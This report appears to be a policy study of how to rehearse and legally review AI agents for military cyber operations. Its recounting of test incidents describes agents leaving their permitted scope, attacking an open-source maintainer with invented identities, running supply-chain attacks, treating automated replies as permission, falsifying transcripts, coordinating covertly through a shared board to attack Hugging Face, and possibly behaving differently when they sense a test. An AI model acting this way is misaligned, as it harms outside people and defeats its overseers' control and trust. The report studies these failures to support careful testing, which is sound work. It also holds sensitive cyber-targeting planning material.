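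One successful rehearsal of an agent shows only that the agent can succeed. A force that keeps rehearsing to see every path the agent could take can judge how close it is with a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next run follows a new path is roughly the share of runs so far whose path occurred exactly once. In Erdem's experiment, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of phases in 100 runs, so at least 96 of them occurred only once. Run 101 would therefore have had about a 96% chance of following another new sequence.

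Planners do better to group runs by the outcomes that matter, such as whether the logistics server stopped and whether the hospital lost service, and estimate how often each occurs. A hundred rehearsals are enough to estimate the 60% success rate fairly well, but with a 2% chance of disturbing the hospital on each run, there is a 13% chance that none of the hundred would do so.

### What a clean series proves

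Suppose the agent rehearses 30 times and never disturbs the hospital. If each run has a probability p of causing a disturbance, and the runs are independent, the probability of 30 clean runs is (1 − p)^30. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this probability falls to 5%. For n clean runs, that rate is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 runs it is about 9.5%. The approximation 3/n gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes.

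This 95% upper bound means that an agent with a rate of 9.5% or more would complete 30 clean runs at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 9.5% also depends on what the planners knew beforehand, so it need not be 95%. The bound is one-sided because only a high rate is a concern. A two-sided 95% interval, like the ones for the cyber ranges, would have an upper limit of 11.6%.

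Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean runs needed to show that a rate is below a chosen limit.

| To show a rate below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many runs. The logistics-server agent, with its 2% rate, would pass a 30-run test 55% of the time.

A long test is hard to pass even for an agent that meets the requirement. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. A force whose agent fails the test therefore can't conclude that the agent exceeds the limit.

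Planners can't ignore a failed series and start again. An agent that fails 9.5% of the time has a 5% chance of completing one 30-run series without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten series. If the configuration has not changed, all the runs count. Showing a failure rate below 1% then takes 473 runs with one failure, instead of 299 with none. If planners rewrite the tasking in response to the failure, the configuration is new and needs a new series.

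These numbers hold only if testers notice every failure. If they notice only 70% of disturbances, 30 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of about 13.6%, and it takes 427 such runs to show a rate below 1%. Agents can also make failures harder to notice. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, though the falsifications were small in scale.

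### Methods that need fewer runs

Hundreds of runs may be affordable but slow. In AISI's most recent range tests, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At those figures, 299 runs would cost about $50,000 and take 192 days on a single replica, so a force in a hurry would need many replicas running in parallel.

Testers can save runs by varying the number they give each task. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. The paper reports that, in an evaluation with 200 items and ten runs of each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs across nine validation settings and reached equivalent overall conclusions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents the method as an open-source tool.

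Stopping early would not save much when the aim is to show that a failure is rare. Without other evidence, it takes at least 299 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, whatever the stopping rule. Stopping early does reduce the number of runs needed to reject a bad agent. If the force ends the test at the first disturbance, an agent with a 2% disturbance rate will use about 50 runs on average, and one with a 10% rate about ten.

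*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, recommends sequential testing for models in general. In sequential testing, the stopping rule accounts for testers checking the results repeatedly, which avoids the mistake of rehearsing until a clean series turns up by chance.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) try to get more information from the runs a tester already has. They separate random variation between runs from differences between tasks, much as the earlier calculation did for different setups of the practice network. Their method assumes that the tested tasks are a random sample of all the tasks of interest, and they warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. It also assumes that the runs are independent. AISI's tests in the summer of 2026 show how both assumptions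 can fail.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an evaluation of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It counted 19 out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. A single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of these actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for the other 17, so those must have come from the remaining nine runs.

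| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share | Chance that ten runs show none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | not estimated |
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% | 43% |

The last column treats each observed share as the true rate and the runs as independent. For Mythos 5, the chance that ten rehearsals would show nothing is (34/43)^10, or about 10%. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from 10% to 36%, so that chance could be anywhere from 35% down to 1%.

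The clean record of the other five models is weaker evidence than it looks. If all 44 runs had used one model, the upper bound on its rate would be 6.6%. An even split gives each model about nine runs, and the upper bound after nine clean runs is 28%, higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5.

The count also gives minor and serious breaches equal weight. AISI says the actions came primarily from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. If one run in 43 went that far, a set of ten rehearsals would include no behaviour that severe 79% of the time. A force could therefore get a fair estimate of how often its agent leaves the scope without seeing its most serious breaches.

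### Misconfigured taskings and leftover material

AISI misconfigured the tasking in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within scope. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks push models towards leaving the scope. However, some agents also left it when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

The 43 runs therefore mix at least two configurations, and the 21% failure rate may not hold for either. If, hypothetically, 20 of the runs had the faulty tasking and accounted for seven of the nine failures, the failure rate would be 35% with the fault and 9% without it. A force that rehearsed ten times with the correct tasking would then have a 40% chance of seeing no failures, rather than the 10% chance implied by the 21% rate.

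Commentators disagree about how much the setup explains. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also points to people's decisions to build agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gives more weight to the similar behaviour of models from several developers.

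How far a force can apply a measured rate to another configuration depends on which view is right. If the setup mostly causes the behaviour, a clear tasking and a closed network should lower the rate a great deal. If the behaviour is common to many models and hard to train away, a new tasking needs the same scrutiny as the old one.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used these. OpenAI (2026) reports that in GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope run, the agent used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Sol's one failure in 35 runs therefore depended partly on another model's earlier run, which makes it poor evidence of how often Sol would leave the scope on a network without material from earlier runs.

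When runs influence each other, a long series contains less information than its length suggests. If n runs fall into groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, the series is worth roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent runs. Suppose a force carries out 30 clean rehearsals in ten sessions of three, and the three agents in each session share stored files. If the files make all three behave alike (r = 1), the force has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to 26%. With a correlation of 0.5, it has the equivalent of 15, and the bound is about 18%.

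Material left over from earlier runs can raise or lower the measured rate at which agents leave scope. Later agents may find a way out of scope in it, or they may use it to solve the task quickly, without reaching the point where an agent on a clean network would have got stuck. Restoring the replica between runs removes the files and accounts stored there but not what an agent has posted elsewhere, which is one more reason to rehearse on a closed network.

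### Starting where earlier runs went wrong

If a dangerous act usually follows a particular situation, testers can start runs from that situation instead of waiting for it to arise. AISI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The concern was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target may later install.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched off the filters against misuse.

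Percentages are hard to interpret without the number of runs. If all three models had the same number of runs, the smallest count per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% interval for Astra would then be about 17% to 44%, and GPT-5.5 could still have a rate of up to 6%.

The 29.2% is also not the chance that Astra attacks in an ordinary run. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The figure therefore describes an agent that already knows that other approaches have failed. To estimate an overall rate, a force would also need to know how often its agent gets into that position:

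P(attack) = P(stuck) × P(attack if stuck)

If 5% of complete rehearsals reached a similar dead end, and 29% of the runs that started there led to an attack, the overall attack rate would be about 1.5%.

Splitting the estimate this way helps most when the event is very rare. For example, the true rate would be 0.1% if 1% of runs reached a dead end and 10% of those ended in an attack. If a force made 1,000 complete runs and 100 more that started from the dead end, the standard error of its estimate would be about 43% of the true rate. If it made all 1,100 runs from the beginning, the standard error would be about 95%, and it would have a one-in-three chance of seeing no attack.

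The estimate covers only attacks that follow that dead end. An agent might also attack an outside system because it mistakes it for part of the target, as the Mythos 5 agent apparently did when it chose its software project. AISI acknowledges that earlier incidents help testers find similar failures, but calls spotting new kinds an urgent, open question.

Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A force that rehearses with automated replies but has an officer answer the agent during the operation is testing a different configuration from the one it will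 use.

### One model, several rates

Four tests in 2026 counted some form of out-of-scope behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a July study in which AISI searched its cyber evaluations for attempts at out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited actions. OpenAI used lessons from the Hugging Face incident to build another test, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the permitted target.

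| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, attempts across cyber evaluations | 12.6% | no figure |
| AISI, two ranges with internet access | 2.9% | no figure |
| AISI, simulated supply-chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI, difficult or impossible tasks | 48% | 0% |

Sol's rates range from 3% to 48%. The results of the two tests with figures for both models also differ on which model is more likely to leave the scope. Both results can be right, because the tests used different situations and one counted completed supply-chain attacks while the other counted any step beyond the permitted target. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's result would have a badly incomplete picture. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings of simulated supply-chain attacks,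 though the system card included them.

A force therefore has to measure an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions under its own tasking and harness, rather than take the rate from a published test. It can use published tests to choose which situations to rehearse.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The Hugging Face incident seems to offer a much larger sample. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began an experiment with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking task. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

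Of the 1,200 agents that found the message board, 700 (58%) attacked, but 58% is not the probability that an agent would decide to attack. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so the 1,200 were not a random sample of the experiment's agents. The vast majority of agents active on the board on the afternoon of 11 July took part, so many of the other 500 had probably stopped using it by then rather than refused. If there were 20,000 agents in total, only 3.5% attacked, but this figure is also misleading because most of the rest never found the board.

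The agents also influenced one another's choices. One of them assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed parts of it on. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with this organiser. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own task at risk, because the results would help the group. When studying how such a group behaves, 1,200 agents on one message board are closer to a single run than to 1,200 separate runs.

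Rehearsing agents one at a time would give little warning of behaviour that spreads from one agent to others. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of setting up a message board. A force that rehearsed a single agent 299 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no board. If it then launched 1,200 agents together, there would be a 70% chance that at least one set up a board, and the others could join even if they would not have set one up themselves. To see this in rehearsal, a force would have to run the whole group several times, with a clean network each time.

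### What more runs cannot cure

More runs make the estimate more precise only for the conditions the force has tested, and the real network may differ in ways nobody has noticed, as in the earlier example of the locked account.

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, shows how this can happen in a careful test. AISI built it as a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the two models succeeded in all 23 completed runs. AISI had intended the agents to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected internal services from the start. Since every run began with this advantage, the perfect record doesn't show whether either model could have got in from outside, and more runs from the same starting position wouldn't have shown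 it either. AISI plans to correct the fault and test both starting positions.

The range also differed from most real networks in several ways that AISI knew about. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

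Differences like these can lead a force to underestimate harm as well as overestimate success. Suppose the logistics-server agent disturbs the hospital only while the hospital's nightly backup is using the shared equipment. The backup overlaps with the operation on one night in ten, and on those nights the agent causes a disturbance in 20% of runs, so the overall rate is 2%. On a replica without the backup, the force could complete 2,995 runs without a disturbance and correctly conclude that the replica's rate is below 0.1%. The rate in the operation would be at least 20 times as high.

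An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the replica. AISI names this possibility as the main limitation of its Astra results. An agent might hold back because it suspects a test, or take risks because it believes nobody can get hurt. A more realistic replica would make recognition less likely, but planners could not rule it out.

The reverse mistake has already caused real intrusions. In one test, the security company Irregular told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The target's invented name happened to match a real domain, and OpenAI reports that the model broke into the website there, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

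Anthropic had similar trouble with one evaluation partner, which told Claude in its tests that it was in a simulation while a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. All four occurred in that one partner's tests, so a rate of four in 9.2 million is almost useless for estimating the risk in the next test with the same fault.

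## How can planners predict effects and timing from a spread of outcomes?

Rehearsals give planners a range of outcomes, but other units need to know what to expect on a particular night. Planners using an agent can only give them probabilities, including the probability that the effect occurs on time. Commanders already work with probabilities when they use bombs or human hackers, so it matters how an agent's uncertainty differs from that of bombs or hackers.

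### What a plan has to specify

NATO's *AJP-3.20*, the alliance's 2020 doctrine for cyberspace operations, defines degrading an asset as reducing its capacity or performance, normally to a specified level. It defines disrupting an asset as stopping it completely for a period, normally with a specified start and end, and destroying it as putting it out of action irreparably. If a commander orders the logistics server disrupted from 02:00 to 04:00, an agent that only slows the server, or destroys it, has not produced the ordered effect.

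*Operationalizing Cyber in Multi-domain Operations* (Shives, Stegner and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing each cyber option as a "cyber strike package", modelled on the packages air planners use. Each package lists the target, the access needed, the type of effect, the timing and how to measure success. The packages in the paper's training exercise also gave the preparation time, the expected duration, whether the effect was reversible and how easily the enemy could trace it.

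In the exercise, the enemy could fire at a target six minutes after detecting it, while many cyber effects took hours or longer to prepare. Student planners often chose effects that would have arrived after the decisive moment. Their timing improved once they used the packages, but Shives and colleagues report no counts. They also had no control group, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

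Cyber effects also don't fit well into targeting procedures designed for bombs. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has published US military slides that describe the joint targeting cycle as "optimized for lethal effects" and less suited to temporary ones.

A package gives single figures for preparation time and duration, but for an agent each is a distribution. In the logistics-server case, suppose a ground unit will advance at 02:00, while the enemy can't redirect its supplies.

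| Item | Single estimate | What planners need from repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | The server stops | The share of runs in which it stops (60%) |
| Start | 02:00 | The share of runs ready by 02:00, for each possible launch time |
| Duration | Two hours | The share of runs in which the server stays down until 04:00 and then recovers |
| Discovery | Unlikely | The chance that defenders notice, for short and long runs |
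| Collateral effects | None expected | The share of runs that disturb the hospital (2%), and for how long |
| Coordination | The unit advances at 02:00 | The chance that everything the unit depends on is ready at the same time |

Planners also need to keep each run's results together, because those results are related. If, for illustration, defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the agent in each hour, a 55-minute run would have about a 5% chance of discovery and a run of four and a half hours about 21%. The runs that finish late are therefore the most likely to have alerted the defenders.

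### How long a run takes

Erdem's runs were too short to show much about delays in an operation that lasts hours. Larger studies of repeated runs have measured tokens instead of time. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Four runs are unlikely to include the rarest delays, so the usual gap between the cheapest and most expensive would be wider over a hundred runs.

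Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the costlier runs, models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models generally used more tokens on problems that all eight models failed than on those that all eight solved. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognise an unsolvable problem and stop.

One stage can cause such a delay. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes a test run in which an attacking agent completed 16 of 20 tasks. The agent tried one late task 15 times, using three approaches, and never succeeded. The unfinished tasks took up a disproportionate share of the run's budget.

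Token counts are only a rough guide to time. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) found that execution time across 60 agent tasks largely followed the number of model calls and tokens. But slow tools can also make a run long, as they did in Erdem's experiment.

*FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test of scientific work, reports task times. One system took a median of 54.9 minutes per task and a mean of 112.8, and a tenth of its tasks took longer than 272.2 minutes. The mean is about twice the median because a few runs were very long, a pattern known as a long tail. These times come from different tasks, so they don't show how much repeated runs of one task would vary.

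### From completion times to a launch time

The *FrontierChallenge* figures still give a plausible shape for a worked example. Suppose the times of successful runs against the logistics server follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The probability that a successful run finishes within time t is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

m is the median and σ sets the length of the tail. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With m = 55 minutes and σ = 1.25, the mean is 120 minutes and the slowest tenth of runs take more than 273 minutes, close to the reported figures.

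| Launch before 02:00 | Successful runs ready by 02:00 | All runs ready by 02:00, if 60% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 53% | 32% |
| 2 hours | 73% | 44% |
| 4 hours | 88% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 96% | 58% |

A planner who knew only the median might launch the agent an hour before the advance, expecting a 60% chance of success, but the chance of being ready on time would be 32%.

Launching earlier risks stopping the server too soon, because half of the successful runs finish within 55 minutes. If the agent stopped the server as soon as it could, a launch at 22:00 would often do so hours before the advance, and administrators might repair it by 02:00. According to NATO's doctrine, effects can be instant or purposely delayed. The force could have the agent only prepare the interruption, then have an officer or a simple timed program trigger it at 02:00. This prevents an early effect, but it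 doesn't help if the agent isn't ready by 02:00, and it gives defenders more time to find the agent.

Planners can also use the time they have already waited to update their forecast. If failed runs continue without result, an agent's chance of ever succeeding falls from 60% at the start to 29% after two hours without success and 15% after four.

Agents' own forecasts are unlikely to help much. Bai and colleagues found that models systematically underestimated how many tokens they would use, and their predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. In Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), *TokenCast*, agents gave ranges before starting. These should have contained the final token count 90% of the time but did so only 52.7% of the time. Ranges from a statistical model trained on earlier runs contained it 82% of the time, which was better but still too narrow.

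The statistical model was most useful once a run had begun. Before the start, its average error was about 2% larger than that of the best competing method, but during the run its error was about 28% smaller. A force could therefore update its estimate at midnight and again at 01:00 instead of relying on the forecast it made at launch. It would first need many recorded runs to build the model. Ouyang and colleagues also tested their model on tokens, not hours.

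### When other units are waiting

A late effect does more harm when other units depend on it. Suppose the server stops at 03:00 instead of 02:00. If the cyber operation stands alone, the force loses half of the planned interruption. If a ground unit has already advanced, expecting the server to be down, the delay could leave the unit exposed for an hour.

The problem grows when a unit needs several effects at once, because it has to wait for the slowest. Suppose the unit needs three separate systems down, and the time for each follows the distribution above. Even if all three runs succeed, the median wait for the last one is 2 hours and 33 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for a single system. If each effect had a 90% chance of being ready by 02:00, all three would be ready by then only 73% of the time.

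Planners can limit the damage from a very slow run by setting a decision time. If nobody has confirmed by 01:30 that the agent is ready, the unit delays its advance or uses another method. The force then loses an opportunity instead of exposing its troops. The confirmation should come from evidence other than the agent's own report.

### Launching three agents together

A force can also launch several agents at once. By the earlier calculation, three agents with independent results raise the chance of at least one success from 60% to 93.6%, but also raise the chance of disturbing the hospital from 2% to 5.9%. The chance of a clean success, with the server down and the hospital undisturbed, rises from about 60% to about 88%.

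Each further agent adds less to the chance of success. A fourth would raise the chance of success by 3.8 percentage points and the chance of a disturbance by 1.9. A fifth would raise them by 1.5 and 1.8 points, so the chance of a clean success peaks at about 90% with four agents.

Using several agents can also shorten the wait, because the force needs only the first success. If all three would eventually succeed and their times were independent, the first would finish within 61 minutes in 90% of cases, compared with 273 minutes for a single successful agent.

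The force can reduce the risk to the hospital by launching the agents one at a time and stopping at the first success. It then uses 1.56 agents on average instead of three. The chance of success is still 93.6%, but the chance of disturbing the hospital falls to about 3.1%. However, three slow runs in a row may not fit into one night, and a failed first run may make the second less likely to succeed.

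If all three agents start together, stopping at the first success saves less, because the others may already have taken most of their actions. An agent stopped midway may leave a system half changed. The agents can also interfere with one another, for example when one agent's failed logins lock an account that another needs.

### Errors that agents share

Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently. They read the same tasking with the same parameters, so if one mistakes a hospital machine for part of the target, the others may well do the same. They also face the same network and often depend on the same provider. In Erdem's experiment, server errors cut Claude's success rate to 61%. If such failures were independent, at least one of three agents would succeed 94% of the time. If every outage hit all three agents, that rate would stay at 61%.

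Using different models doesn't guarantee that their failures are independent. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, all eight models solved 230 of the 500 problems and all eight failed another 100, so each model solved between 46% and 80% of the problems. If the models had failed independently, all eight would have solved at most about 84 problems and failed at most about four. They agreed far more often because some problems were easy for all of them and others were hard for all of them. The models also shared one harness, which may have contributed to the agreement.

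In the earlier example of an account that is locked on half of all nights, a single agent succeeds 90% of the time on good nights and 30% on bad ones. Three agents launched on the same night face the same condition, so at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time on good nights and 65.7% on bad ones. The average is 83%, lower than the 93.6% expected from three independent runs that each have a 60% chance of success.

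A shared cause affects the risk to the hospital differently. Suppose, as before, that agents can disturb the hospital only during its backup, which runs on one night in ten, and that each agent then has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance of at least one disturbance is 4.9%, slightly lower than for independent agents. But the chance that two or more agents disturb the hospital on the same night rises from 0.1% to 1%, and repeated disturbances are likely to do more harm than one.

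| Method | At least one success | Hospital disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60% | 2% |
| Three together, independent | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Up to three in turn, stopping at the first success | 93.6% | 3.1% |
| Three together, same account and same backup | 83% | 4.9% |
| Three that always behave alike | 60% | 2% |

Planners can find out which row applies by rehearsing the agents in groups of three and counting how often they fail together. Rehearsing one agent at a time gives only the first row.

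### Commanders already accept uncertainty

An experienced commander might object that this problem isn't new, since military planners have always worked with probabilities and use artillery even though shells scatter. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop on AI in cyber operations where participants acknowledged that commanders have long struggled to judge what is reasonable under uncertainty. Pouw and Pijpers, in the earlier Lieber Institute article, also argue that many of the difficulties people blame on AI come from the law or from cyberspace itself.

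Planners describe the scatter of a weapon by its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons land. If misses follow the same bell curve in every direction, the share that land within a distance r is

P(r) = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

If bombs have a CEP of 10 metres, 94% land within 20 metres of the target and 99.8% within 30. Planners combine this spread with the bomb's effect on that type of target to estimate the probability of damage, and add weapons until the probability is high enough. The arithmetic for independent weapons is the same as for independent agents. If each bomb has a 60% chance of destroying the target, three bombs have a 93.6% chance.

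To estimate collateral damage, planners draw an area around the aim point based on the weapon's blast and fragments, then look for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If the expected harm is too great, they can choose a smaller weapon, a different angle or another time of day. The US military says its published method does not predict the actual outcome. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions and delivery errors, so a commander who approves a strike on this basis accepts some risk that nobody has calculated.

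Human operators also vary. Shives and colleagues gave groups of students the same scenario, and under time pressure some fell back on conventional weapons even though they had cyber options. In 2025, Justin Lin and colleagues had ten professional security testers examine the same university network. An AI agent scored higher than nine of them and lower than the tenth. This shows differences between people, but not how much one person's results would change on a second attempt.

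### How an agent's uncertainty differs

Planners know a bomb's spread of outcomes much better than an AI agent's. Manufacturers and armed forces can test the same bomb design many times, and physics explains most of the scatter. By contrast, the Lieber Institute's workshop report concludes that available methods for testing AI systems are limited and often can't give a commander much more certainty.

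A bomb's distribution of outcomes is also more stable than an agent's. A bomb design that landed within 10 metres of its target half the time last year will normally do so this year, but an agent's success rate can change with a model update, a new harness or a reworded tasking.

A bomb with a CEP of 10 metres will not hit a hospital five kilometres away through ordinary scatter, so distance protects the people there. Distance does not protect them from an agent's mistake, because an agent with a wrong address can reach a hospital in another country as easily as a machine in the next rack. A filter on permitted addresses would restore only part of the protection that distance gives.

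Human operators may vary as much as agents, but a commander can ask them beforehand how they will recognise the hospital's machines, and an investigator or a court can hold them responsible for a mistake. An agent's explanation is weaker evidence of what it will do, and no one can punish an agent, so responsibility for its mistakes rests with the people who chose, configured and approved it.

### Where the comparison is less clear

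The argument from stability holds only if the enemy does not interfere with the weapon. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, and that Russian jamming cut this to 6% within six weeks. The distribution of results on a test range can therefore predict a shell's performance in combat as poorly as it predicts an agent's.

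The argument from distance accounts for scatter but not for mistakes about the target. In May 1999, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because planners had confused it with a Yugoslav military procurement office. The bombs landed where the planners had aimed them, so the planners could not have foreseen the error from the CEP. An agent that attacks the wrong machine makes a similar mistake, but it may choose the machine during the operation, when nobody has time to check.

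The reply is weakest against human cyber operations, which have also gone wrong in ways their planners probably did not expect. Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat in February 2022, at the start of its invasion of Ukraine, also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. After the 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid, the security company Dragos concluded that the attackers had meant to disable protective equipment and cause lasting damage. But they had written the equipment's network addresses in the wrong order, and the power was back in about an hour.

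A conventional exploit written for one version of a program may work nearly every time until an administrator installs an update, and then never work again. If one method fails, an agent may try another, so it can be more likely than a fixed exploit to achieve the effect, even though its actions are harder to predict.

Forces may also know less about how much human operators' results vary than about how much agents' results vary. A force can restore its practice network and run the same agent a hundred times, but a human team remembers the first attempt and improves. A human team's reputation for reliability is therefore based mostly on operations against different targets, many of them secret.

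## What does the law require commanders and their lawyers to foresee?

Planners can give a commander a range of possible outcomes, but a lawyer has to judge whether that range is acceptable. International humanitarian law, the rules for fighting an armed conflict, requires foresight at two points. Before adopting a weapon, a state reviews whether it could lawfully use it. Before each attack, planners apply targeting law, which governs the choice of target and the protection of civilians. An agent could pass the review and still be the wrong choice against the logistics server on a particular night. Both sets of rules are mainly about effects, so taking a different path each time does not by itself make an agent unlawful, but no treaty specifies how probable a harm must be before it counts.

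### The weapons review

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state can't field a weapon whose use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and it must restrict how its forces use one that would be prohibited in some. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that more than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out these reviews.

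Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 also binds states outside the protocol as customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol but still review weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. Buchan derives a narrower duty from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. That duty would require states to review a weapon before it enters service, and only for compliance with humanitarian law. Article 36 applies earlier, as soon as a state begins to study a weapon, and covers every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

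Under US policy, a language-model agent might get no review if officials classed it as a tool for gaining access rather than as a weapon. According to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), the Defense Department's Law of War Manual requires a legal review before the department acquires a cyber weapon, but adds that not every cyber capability is a weapon. The department's separate directive on autonomy in weapon systems has stricter checks, but it excludes cyberspace capabilities.

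### What counts as the weapon?

Buchan describes a widely accepted view that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks. A language model by itself does not fit this description because it only produces text. But reviewing only the tool that stops the server would leave out the model, which selects where to use the tool.

State practice points towards reviewing the whole system. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a review of a missile system must cover a targeting sensor installed as part of it. Buchan applies similar reasoning to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, which detects an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land and decides whether to fire. He treats the entire system as a weapon because one unbroken chain runs from identifying the target to engaging it. An agent that finds a server and then interrupts it has the same kind of chain.

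Even if the model were not part of the weapon, it would probably be a "means" of warfare, a term that covers equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. States bound by Article 36 must review means as well as weapons, so it makes little difference to them which one the model is. The distinction matters more for the United States, which reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

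The measurements of agents also support reviewing the whole configuration, since a finding that the model alone is lawful would mean little. In software repair, changing the harness nearly halved one model's success rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of out-of-scope behaviour varied widely from test to test.

It is harder to decide whether the tasking belongs in the weapons review, because it changes with every operation. Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to foresee every misuse. They could workably review the model, harness, settings and tools together for a stated type of tasking, such as interrupting a server at a known address, and leave planners to assess each particular tasking under targeting law.

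A state that buys or rents a model can't rely on the seller's assurances or another state's review. Buchan explains that the acquiring state must conduct its own review, partly because it may combine the product with other equipment in ways the seller never considered. A force does this when it puts a commercial model in its own harness.

### When does a change require a new review?

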